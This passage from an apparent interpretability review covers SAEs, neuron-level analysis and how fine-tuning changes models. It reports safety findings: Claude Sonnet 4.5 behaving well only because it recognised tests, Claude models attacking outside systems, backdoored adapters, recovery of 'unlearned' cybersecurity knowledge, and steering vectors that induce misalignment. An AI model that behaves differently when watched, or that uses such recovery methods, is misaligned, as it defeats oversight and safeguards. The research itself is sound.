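Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test in 2025. They tried to detect whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful, including when the request contained a jailbreak (text meant to get around the model's refusal). They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected SAEs to do well on the new prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than one that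 uses the whole activation.

The result was the opposite. An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training distribution and 0.999 on the new one. A classifier on the single best SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. A classifier on about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

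Some of the information was already missing from the SAE's output. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by 0.048 on the new prompts and barely changed on the familiar ones. They aren't sure why SAEs did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may not have learned the right concepts cleanly. Either way, an engineer who has labelled examples of a concept should fit a probe before looking for it in an SAE.

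The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data, though it had not set out to test them for this. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that responds to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The team then cleaned the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed. But Smith and colleagues point to work that found similar flaws without SAEs, by looking at the texts on which a linear probe scored highest. Inspecting fine-tuning data is a more promising use of SAE features than classification.

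### AxBench

Someone who wants to change a concept in a model has to do more than detect it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering. For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, they drew 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. The training data for each concept had 72 examples that contained it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not. The detection test also included passages that used a related word in a different sense.

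In the steering tests, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that is fluent and follows the instruction but never mentions the concept scores 0 overall. If the same answer earns 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the others, it scores 1.5.

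| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. It beat the SAEs on both tests. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to both detect the concept and steer towards it. It was the only method of editing activations that came near fine-tuning. All of these methods need labelled examples, which an SAE doesn't, but a language model can write 72 examples at very little cost.

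The table also supports the lesson Tiwari and colleagues drew from probes for truth, that good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but was worse at steering than the SAEs. Using the training data to choose a better SAE feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Someone choosing a feature to edit should therefore look at its effects on the rest of the model. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

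Wu and colleagues attribute SAEs' poor performance at least partly to their labels, which often describe a single token when the feature represents something more abstract. Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up by labelling features of Gemma-2-9B with the tags people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, instead of using a language model to write the labels. A feature matched the tag "baseball" if it was active through much of the text in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. They discarded features with little predicted effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

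In several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. This is an improvement, but the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, and the new concepts seem easier, since prompting also did better on them. The procedure also picks concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, so an engineer who starts from a particular concept, such as refunds, may not find one. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in products.

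### Two laboratories change course

Smith and colleagues found their own results disheartening but would not have changed direction because of them alone. They also considered other teams' negative results on probing, making models forget knowledge, and steering (AxBench). They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat a baseline. The team paused fundamental research on SAEs but kept them as a tool.

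Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, applied this reasoning to the team's whole programme. The team used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks a measurable task that stands in for a practical goal, such as stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data, and tries the simplest methods first. In 2024 it judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features, but nobody could tell how a slightly smaller error would affect any practical use of an SAE.

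Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but only because it had learned to recognise the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The SAE results were one of several reasons for the change. Models had also become capable enough to show the behaviours that worry safety researchers, and most interpretability methods struggled with long reasoning and with agents. The advice is that SAEs are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, but a purpose-built dataset works better once the target is known.

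Anthropic has since made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on December 3 that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year had turned towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reach an answer. The team also spends more time investigating real incidents, such as those in which Claude models attacked outside computer systems. It says it needs to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, which is close to the question an engineer asks before fine-tuning. Work on SAEs continues on a smaller scale, including a new variant from the Anthropic Fellows Program in the June 2026 edition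 of *Circuits Updates*.

### The renewed case for neurons

Other researchers have returned to neurons. Neurons have a practical advantage over SAE features for adaptation because each neuron has its own weights in the model, which researchers can delete, freeze or train. An SAE feature has no weights in the original model, so using it means translating it into a change to the activations or to many weights at once.

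*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Its method uses gradients to trace which neurons contribute to a behaviour, without training a second network. But a sparse unit can still have several meanings, and Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 evaluation in which SAE features were more specific to one concept than neurons were.

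*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) goes further and argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to read. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after he added architectural improvements that others had introduced to help deep networks learn. He kept the model size and training data the same.

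Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that one neuron covered many kinds of car in small versions, while separate neurons covered specific cars in large ones. This suggests that superposition isn't the main cause of polysemantic neurons. If it were, smaller networks should combine more unrelated concepts in each neuron.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role grows from an initial concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might well call the neuron's inputs unrelated.

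In current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign, called a pole, can have its own role. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

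Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on when two jobs count as one and on how weak an activation can be before it is ignored. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to sea voyages and steam engines, so deleting it might slightly damage the model's writing about steamships. An engineer could foresee that side effect more easily than one that links unrelated topics, such as cats and cars.

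Some evidence against reading a layer in neurons comes from older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image model from 2012, with the principal components of its activations, which are the directions in which they vary most. Explanations based on the principal components were more complete and easier to understand. This fits Cammarata's view that early architectures produced messy neurons, and is weak evidence about current models.

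In November, Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%.

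They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and describe in words what each one does. Given only the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a neighbouring topic. A stricter test removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with values the judge had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

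These descriptions would help anyone deciding which neurons to train, because they suggest what else an edit might affect. They are most reliable for strong activations, so they are most likely to miss weak responses, such as the Titanic neuron's response to steam engines. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

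### How many neurons does a model need?

The 92.2% comes from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and leaves out some of its neurons. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) recalculates the figure. Goodfire's rule kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If one ranks all the neurons together instead, 12% are enough to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%, so the model is still quite sparse, though less so than a 92.2% cut would imply.

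inneratom-ai also measured 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and asked how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have far more neurons, so the number they needed went up:

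| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

No one could read through 286,000 neurons for a single token, so at this size neurons are practical only with automatic descriptions and a method such as attribution patching to narrow the search. The count doesn't refute Cammarata, because it measures how many neurons a prediction needs, while his 90% figure is about what each neuron does. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test his claim. The count also covers everything needed to predict the next token, including grammar and formatting. A single concept may depend on far fewer neurons, and only that smaller number matters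 to the company that wants to change how its assistant talks about refunds.

In mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons look unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent specialisation came from how the tokens were sorted. Goodfire's model may differ because its router depends much less on which token it is handling, but inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there. Where the selectivity comes mostly from routing, an edit to an expert neuron may stay specific only while the router keeps sending it the same kind of token, and fine-tuning could change which tokens it receives.

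## What does fine-tuning change inside a model?

When a model succeeds at a task after fine-tuning that it failed before, its outputs don't show what changed inside it. Training may have built a new mechanism or made the model rely more on one it already had. If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing parts, descriptions of the base model's neurons stay useful after training, and an ability that seems lost may be easy to restore. If it builds new parts, researchers have to analyse each fine-tuned model from scratch.

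### Wrappers around old abilities

Early evidence favoured the view that fine-tuning reuses a model's existing abilities. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial strings of letters, which let them control what abilities the models learned. One ability was counting how often the letter "a" appears in a string. They then fine-tuned a model to count "b" on strings that each had exactly one more "b" than "a". A model can get all these examples right by counting "a" as before and adding 1, without learning to count "b". Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

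After fine-tuning, the model did badly at counting "a". A linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from its intermediate layers, and deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count them but damaged the new ability. Retraining the model to count "a" took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had started out counting "b". When pretraining had also included many examples of counting "b", relearning to count "a" took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

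The data in this experiment strongly favored a wrapper, and the learning rate was low, a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, probes recovered the old count less well when pretraining had contained little counting of "b". Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer whose weights they had compiled from a written program. Its attention stayed on "a" unless the learning rate was higher and the data lacked the shortcut.

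They got a similar result with language models that write short children's stories. They trained these models to stop writing plot twists, and after one version of this training, 12% of a model's stories still had one. The rate was also 12% for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the first model's rate rose to 56% and the control's to 31%.

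### The same heads after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether fine-tuning reuses the mechanisms already in a full-sized language model. They used an entity-tracking task, in which the prompt lists seven boxes and the object in each, then asks what one box contains. Llama-7B got 66% of these right, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%.

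Using path patching, Prakash and colleagues identified a circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out the task. It consisted of 72 attention heads. They then replaced the output of every other head with its average and measured what the 72 could do alone, in Llama-7B and in three models fine-tuned from it:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | All heads | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
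| Llama-7B | nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less. The heads under study also had the same functions in all four models. Some detect the right object's position in the list, others pass this position to the last token, and a final group uses it to find the object and copy it into the answer.

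To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues patched activations between models instead of between inputs. They ran a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B on the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of one group of heads at a time in Llama-7B with those from the fine-tuned model. Patching only the heads that copy the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' full accuracy. This could only work because fine-tuning had left the two models with compatible representations.

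In the arithmetic models, though, the 72 heads score 9 to 10 points below the whole model. A separate search in those models found 175 heads, roughly the original set plus about a hundred others with the same functions. Fine-tuning added many components, even if it added no new method. These tests kept all the MLP blocks active, so they could have missed changes there. Llama-7B already did the task far better than chance (14%), so fine-tuning had an existing mechanism to improve.

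### Rewired connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues objected to this last point in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025). People usually fine-tune a model because it does a task badly, so the researchers chose five kinds of mathematics problem on which the base models had low accuracy, including addition, least common multiples and number sequences. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and extracted a circuit before training and at ten checkpoints.

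In their circuits, a node is a component and an edge is a connection through which one component affects another. They scored each edge by attribution patching, averaging the gradient over five points between the two activations, and kept the top 5%. They then measured how quickly the circuit changed. For nodes and edges separately, they calculated

$$\text{rate of change} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,C},$$

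where $c_k$ is how many changed in the $k$-th of the $n$ steps between checkpoints, and $C$ is how many the circuit had before training. In the three tasks they compared most closely, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed. The changes shrank as accuracy rose.

Some of this gap comes from how nodes and edges are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. If a head has four edges and training replaces two of them, half of its edges have changed but the number of nodes has not. The initial circuits are also hard to interpret. They reproduced more than 77% of the base model's behaviour, but that behaviour was largely wrong answers. One would expect a circuit that gets sums right to have different connections from one that gets them wrong.

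Both studies could therefore be right. Prakash and colleagues mostly compared which heads take part and what they do, whereas Wang and colleagues compared how the parts connect. A model may learn a new task by joining old components in new ways. In line with this, Wang and colleagues could approximate the circuit for a two-step calculation by merging the circuits for its two steps. (They also gave larger LoRA adapters to the layers where the most edges had changed.)

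### Comparing a model with its base

To extract a circuit, one must already know which task to examine. An engineer who worries about side effects doesn't know this, and can instead use model diffing, which compares the internal states of two related models. In the simplest version, one runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same $N$ prompts and subtracts their activations. With the formula in Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, the average difference at layer $\ell$ is

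$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,t}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,t}(x_i)\right),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in prompt $x_i$. Averaging within each prompt first keeps long prompts from dominating.

Suppose the base model represents one prompt as $(4, 1)$ and another as $(-2, 3)$, and the fine-tuned model represents them as $(4.5, 1.2)$ and $(-1.5, 2.8)$. The differences are $(0.5, 0.2)$ and $(0.5, -0.2)$, and their average is $(0.5, 0)$. Subtracting removes the prompts' own content, which is much larger than the change, and averaging removes the part of the change that varied between them. This leaves a shift that fine-tuning applies to every prompt. Researchers can translate this shift into words with a lens, or add a multiple of it to the activations and see what the model writes.

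Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that this works very well after narrow fine-tuning, which is training on a single topic or behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that amplifying the average difference was often enough to reveal what Minder and colleagues had trained a model to do. A constant shift is probably an easy way to fit examples that all push in the same direction. Mixing in even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones made the traces harder to read.

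A difference from the base model can also come from the fine-tuning process itself. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the activations of the two versions almost perfectly. But LoRA training itself also changed the activations in a way that was detectable from the first layer (AUC of 0.99 to 1.00), whatever the data contained. The direction that separated correct from incorrect training was largely distinct from this change, but it performed near chance when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions.

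Anyone who wants to know what a dataset taught a model should therefore compare the fine-tuned model with both the base model and a second model fine-tuned in the same way on neutral data. They should also test any direction they find on reworded prompts.

### How much depends on the training method

Minder and colleagues studied model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known, unusual behaviour to test methods for detecting it. Szablewski and colleagues asked whether such models are easier to read than models that pick up a behaviour in ordinary training. They built 61 model organisms from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military.

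They instilled each quirk in seven ways. Six used SFT on chat transcripts, SFT on synthetic documents such as news articles, or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, they worked the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used and repeated that whole stage of training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. They tuned the training to make almost all versions show a given quirk about equally often, so a stronger behaviour can't explain why one version is easier to read.

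The main measure used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's success varied widely between versions that behaved almost identically. The seventh method usually gave models that were among the hardest to read. Otherwise, the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the base model and the reading technique. Changing only the source of the training text made a clear difference, but shuffling the data made little. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated data reliably hid the traces, but here it lowered the oracle's score in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four.

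Distillation, in which Szablewski and colleagues trained a fresh "student" model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk, hid the quirks far better. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the students. For students of DPO-trained models, the rate was only 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training text has an unnatural style. A student learns only from its teacher's normal writing, so it doesn't pick up that style.

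These were models of about a billion parameters with trivial quirks, and larger models may differ. Still, finding nothing unusual in the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base is weak evidence that training had no side effects, especially after DPO or training on another model's outputs. Methods that compared a model with its base worked better than methods that used one model alone. This gives the engineer who did the fine-tuning an advantage over an outside auditor, because the engineer has the base model.

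### Neurons keep their roles

Average differences give a single direction per layer but don't show which parts of the model produce it. Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program look for those parts among the MLP neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that neurons often seem to mix unrelated topics partly because researchers have described them by the text that activates them. They also use the J-lens to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases.

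Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and their outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are more orderly than they look. Some edits would still be imprecise, though. For example, deleting the "John" neuron would affect answers about both hacking and the Bible.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. The fine-tuned models included some with backdoors, which make a model show a behaviour only after a trigger, and some that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining.

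This is compatible with the rewired circuits. A neuron's incoming weights determine when it is active, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds. If fine-tuning mostly changes the incoming weights and leaves the outgoing ones alone, a circuit analysis will find new connections while the neurons keep their old meanings. One could then also interpret a fine-tuned model using descriptions made for its base model.

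Shone and Dunlap tested the practical value of this in a blind audit. A Chinese news report on the two studies, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the results. The test set had 68 LoRA adapters, 58 of them with a hidden behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Correct |
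|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Also the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model most | 61% |
| Also readings from neurons | 75% |

In one case, the adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Of the 35-point improvement, 21 points came from information about what fine-tuning had changed and 14 from the neurons. Most of the adapters were public ones built to carry a specific behaviour, so the warning from Szablewski and colleagues applies here too, and side effects of ordinary fine-tuning may be harder to find.

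Neurons chosen by their meaning also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### What unlearning leaves behind

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to remove knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. They usually judge this process, called unlearning, by whether the model starts failing questions on the subject. If fine-tuning tends to put wrappers around existing abilities rather than remove them, a model could fail those questions and still contain the answers.

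Experiments that did not look inside the model had already provided evidence of this. According to 凤凰网, Deeb and Roger in 2024 retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on other lost facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

Shone and Dunlap tested 23 publicly available unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the usual test, where the model picks a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

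The neurons showed that the methods lowered the scores in two ways. Some methods act much like a backdoor triggered by text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful in the usual test worked this way. Others suppress the answer late in the network, after earlier layers have produced it. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forbidden text less likely, does this, as do the related methods NPO, SimNPO and TAR. They increase the activity of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50 and by several hundred with TAR.

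In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the right answers rank first again. That resembles the 5 to 15 neurons in Jain and colleagues' letter-counting model. Deleting a fact properly seems to require changing far more neurons. In Shone and Dunlap's companion study, making a model fail on a single fact required changing 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. After they disabled the neurons for the fact that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead.

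The nine unlearned models that no longer ranked most of the right answers first may not have forgotten them either. Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shift the model's activations in one direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing this shift raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Blocking dangerous answers is useful even if the model retains the knowledge. But someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them again to try to recover that knowledge, and a low score on multiple-choice questions is no evidence that the attempt would fail. A developer who wants to show that the knowledge is gone should at least rank the full answers by probability and try some retraining, neither of which requires reading neurons.

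### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. The models then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. This didn't happen when the training requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The flawed code was the same in both cases, so the models must have learned something from the apparent intent behind it.

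Later that year, researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activations before and after this kind of training. Some of the features that had become more active represented personas, or types of character that appear in the pretraining text. The most influential represented a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned model reduced them.

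This explains why such narrow training has such broad effects. A model pretrained on human writing can already imitate careless or malicious people. Making one such persona more active raises the probability of every example of secretly flawed code, which may be easier than learning a rule that applies only to code. The persona then also affects the model's advice about health or money. On this account, fine-tuning produced new misaligned behaviour by strengthening a mechanism that came from pretraining.

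Cao and colleagues showed that a model can become misaligned in this way without any change to its weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then ran it and the base model on 6,000 coding requests with the answers removed. From these runs they computed the average difference $v_\ell$, as in the formula above, and added $3v_\ell$ to the base model's activations at selected layers while it processed a prompt and generated the first few tokens of its answer.

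The modified model was tested on two sets of harmful requests, covering 16 categories such as malware and disinformation, and answers were counted if they were both harmful and coherent. The unmodified model gave almost no such answers. With the added vector, it gave harmful answers in all 16 categories, and more often overall than the model fine-tuned on insecure code. Its answers also contained less stray code. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports had a similar effect. The effect appeared in several model families, although its strength varied. The middle-to-late layers generally gave the strongest and most stable results. Larger multiples of the vector increased the number of harmful answers at first, then reduced it as the text became incoherent.

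The vector comes from prompts alone, so fine-tuning had shifted the model's state before the model wrote any insecure code. A constant shift is also enough to reproduce much of the damage. It is less clear whether this shift represents a persona. Betley and colleagues got harmful answers to harmless questions, but both of Cao and colleagues' tests use requests that the model should refuse, so a vector that merely weakened refusal would score highly on them. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which even random vectors made models comply with more harmful requests. One would therefore need to compare the vector with random ones of the same length and try it on harmless questions. If it does carry a persona, developers could watch for that direction, or suppress it, during training.

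## Can interpretability show which layers or parameters to train?

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens and reconnects parts that a model already has, an engineer could look for those parts first and train only those. Researchers call this "locate, then tune". They measure how much a task depends on each layer, matrix or neuron of the pretrained model, train the ones that matter most and freeze the rest. Training fewer weights takes less memory, and it may also preserve the model's other abilities.

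The parts a model uses for a task may not be the best ones to train, though this approach assumes they are. A layer can be essential to a task but need no change, so training it gains nothing. If the analysis picked the right layers, training them should beat training a random set of the same size as well as training all layers. Beating all-layer training isn't enough evidence by itself, because training fewer layers sometimes helps whichever ones they are.

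### Surgical fine-tuning

The choice of layers to train can matter. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) adapted image models to seven datasets that differed from the original training data in one of three ways. It tuned a small block of neighbouring layers and froze the rest, which often worked better than full fine-tuning. The best block depended on how the data differed, and for corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, it was the first few layers. Blurred photographs of familiar objects mainly require changes to a network's early processing, and its later layers may already be close to optimal.

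The paper also tested automatic ways to choose layers. One ranks layers by relative gradient norm, the size of the loss gradient divided by the size of the layer's weights. Tuning only the high-ranking layers outperformed full fine-tuning. The ranking needs labelled examples and a backward pass, but no understanding of what any layer does, so interpretability methods should have to outperform it too.

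### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

In the same year, Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT models store individual facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally and saved the activations. They ran it again with noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and restored one saved activation at a time. If the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 60% to 5% and restoring one activation raises it to 35%, that activation has an effect of 30 percentage points. MLP blocks had their strongest effects in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

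Meng and colleagues then changed facts by editing an MLP block in that region, with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the block's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ for each key $k$. Here the key is the pattern of neuron activations for the subject. To make the memory return a new value $v^*$ instead, it replaces $W$ with

$$W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1} k},$$

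where $C$ describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Multiplying this matrix by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k = (1, 0)$, the output for a key at a right angle, $(0, 1)$, doesn't change at all. The output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves by 60% of the change made for $k$, so subjects with similar keys can change too.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing gave essentially no guidance about which layer to edit when overwriting a fact with a new one. The paper compared the results of editing facts at different layers with the tracing effects for the same facts. Some layers were better for editing than others, largely regardless of where tracing had located the fact. Many had taken ROME's success as evidence that causal tracing had found the right place, but the paper pointed out that a successful edit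 does not show that the location was necessary or the best one.

This can happen because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If layer 15 normally adds 4 to the score for "Seattle", an edit at layer 8 or layer 20 that adds 6 to the score for "Paris" can still change the answer. Tracing finds activations that carry the fact, but it doesn't measure how easily an edit at another layer could override it.

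The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, which can also change a behaviour from many places in the network. But the negative result doesn't carry over directly. ROME writes one fact into one layer and leaves the others unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts many layers together on thousands of examples, so a later layer can learn to use an earlier layer's new output. People also judge fine-tuning by different standards, such as accuracy on new inputs. And Hase and colleagues tested only one kind of localisation, on facts the models already knew. Other methods might still find good layers to train, but confirming this requires training those layers.

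### Adaptive-LoRA

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, ran such a test in October. Their method, Adaptive-LoRA, scores each layer of the frozen model by ablation. For an input $x$, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its own top choice of next token. The method sets the output of layer $\ell$'s attention block to zero and measures the new probability, then does the same for the MLP block. The layer's score is

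$$I_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(\left|p(x) - p_\ell^{\mathrm{attn}}(x)\right| + \left|p(x) - p_\ell^{\mathrm{MLP}}(x)\right|\right),$$

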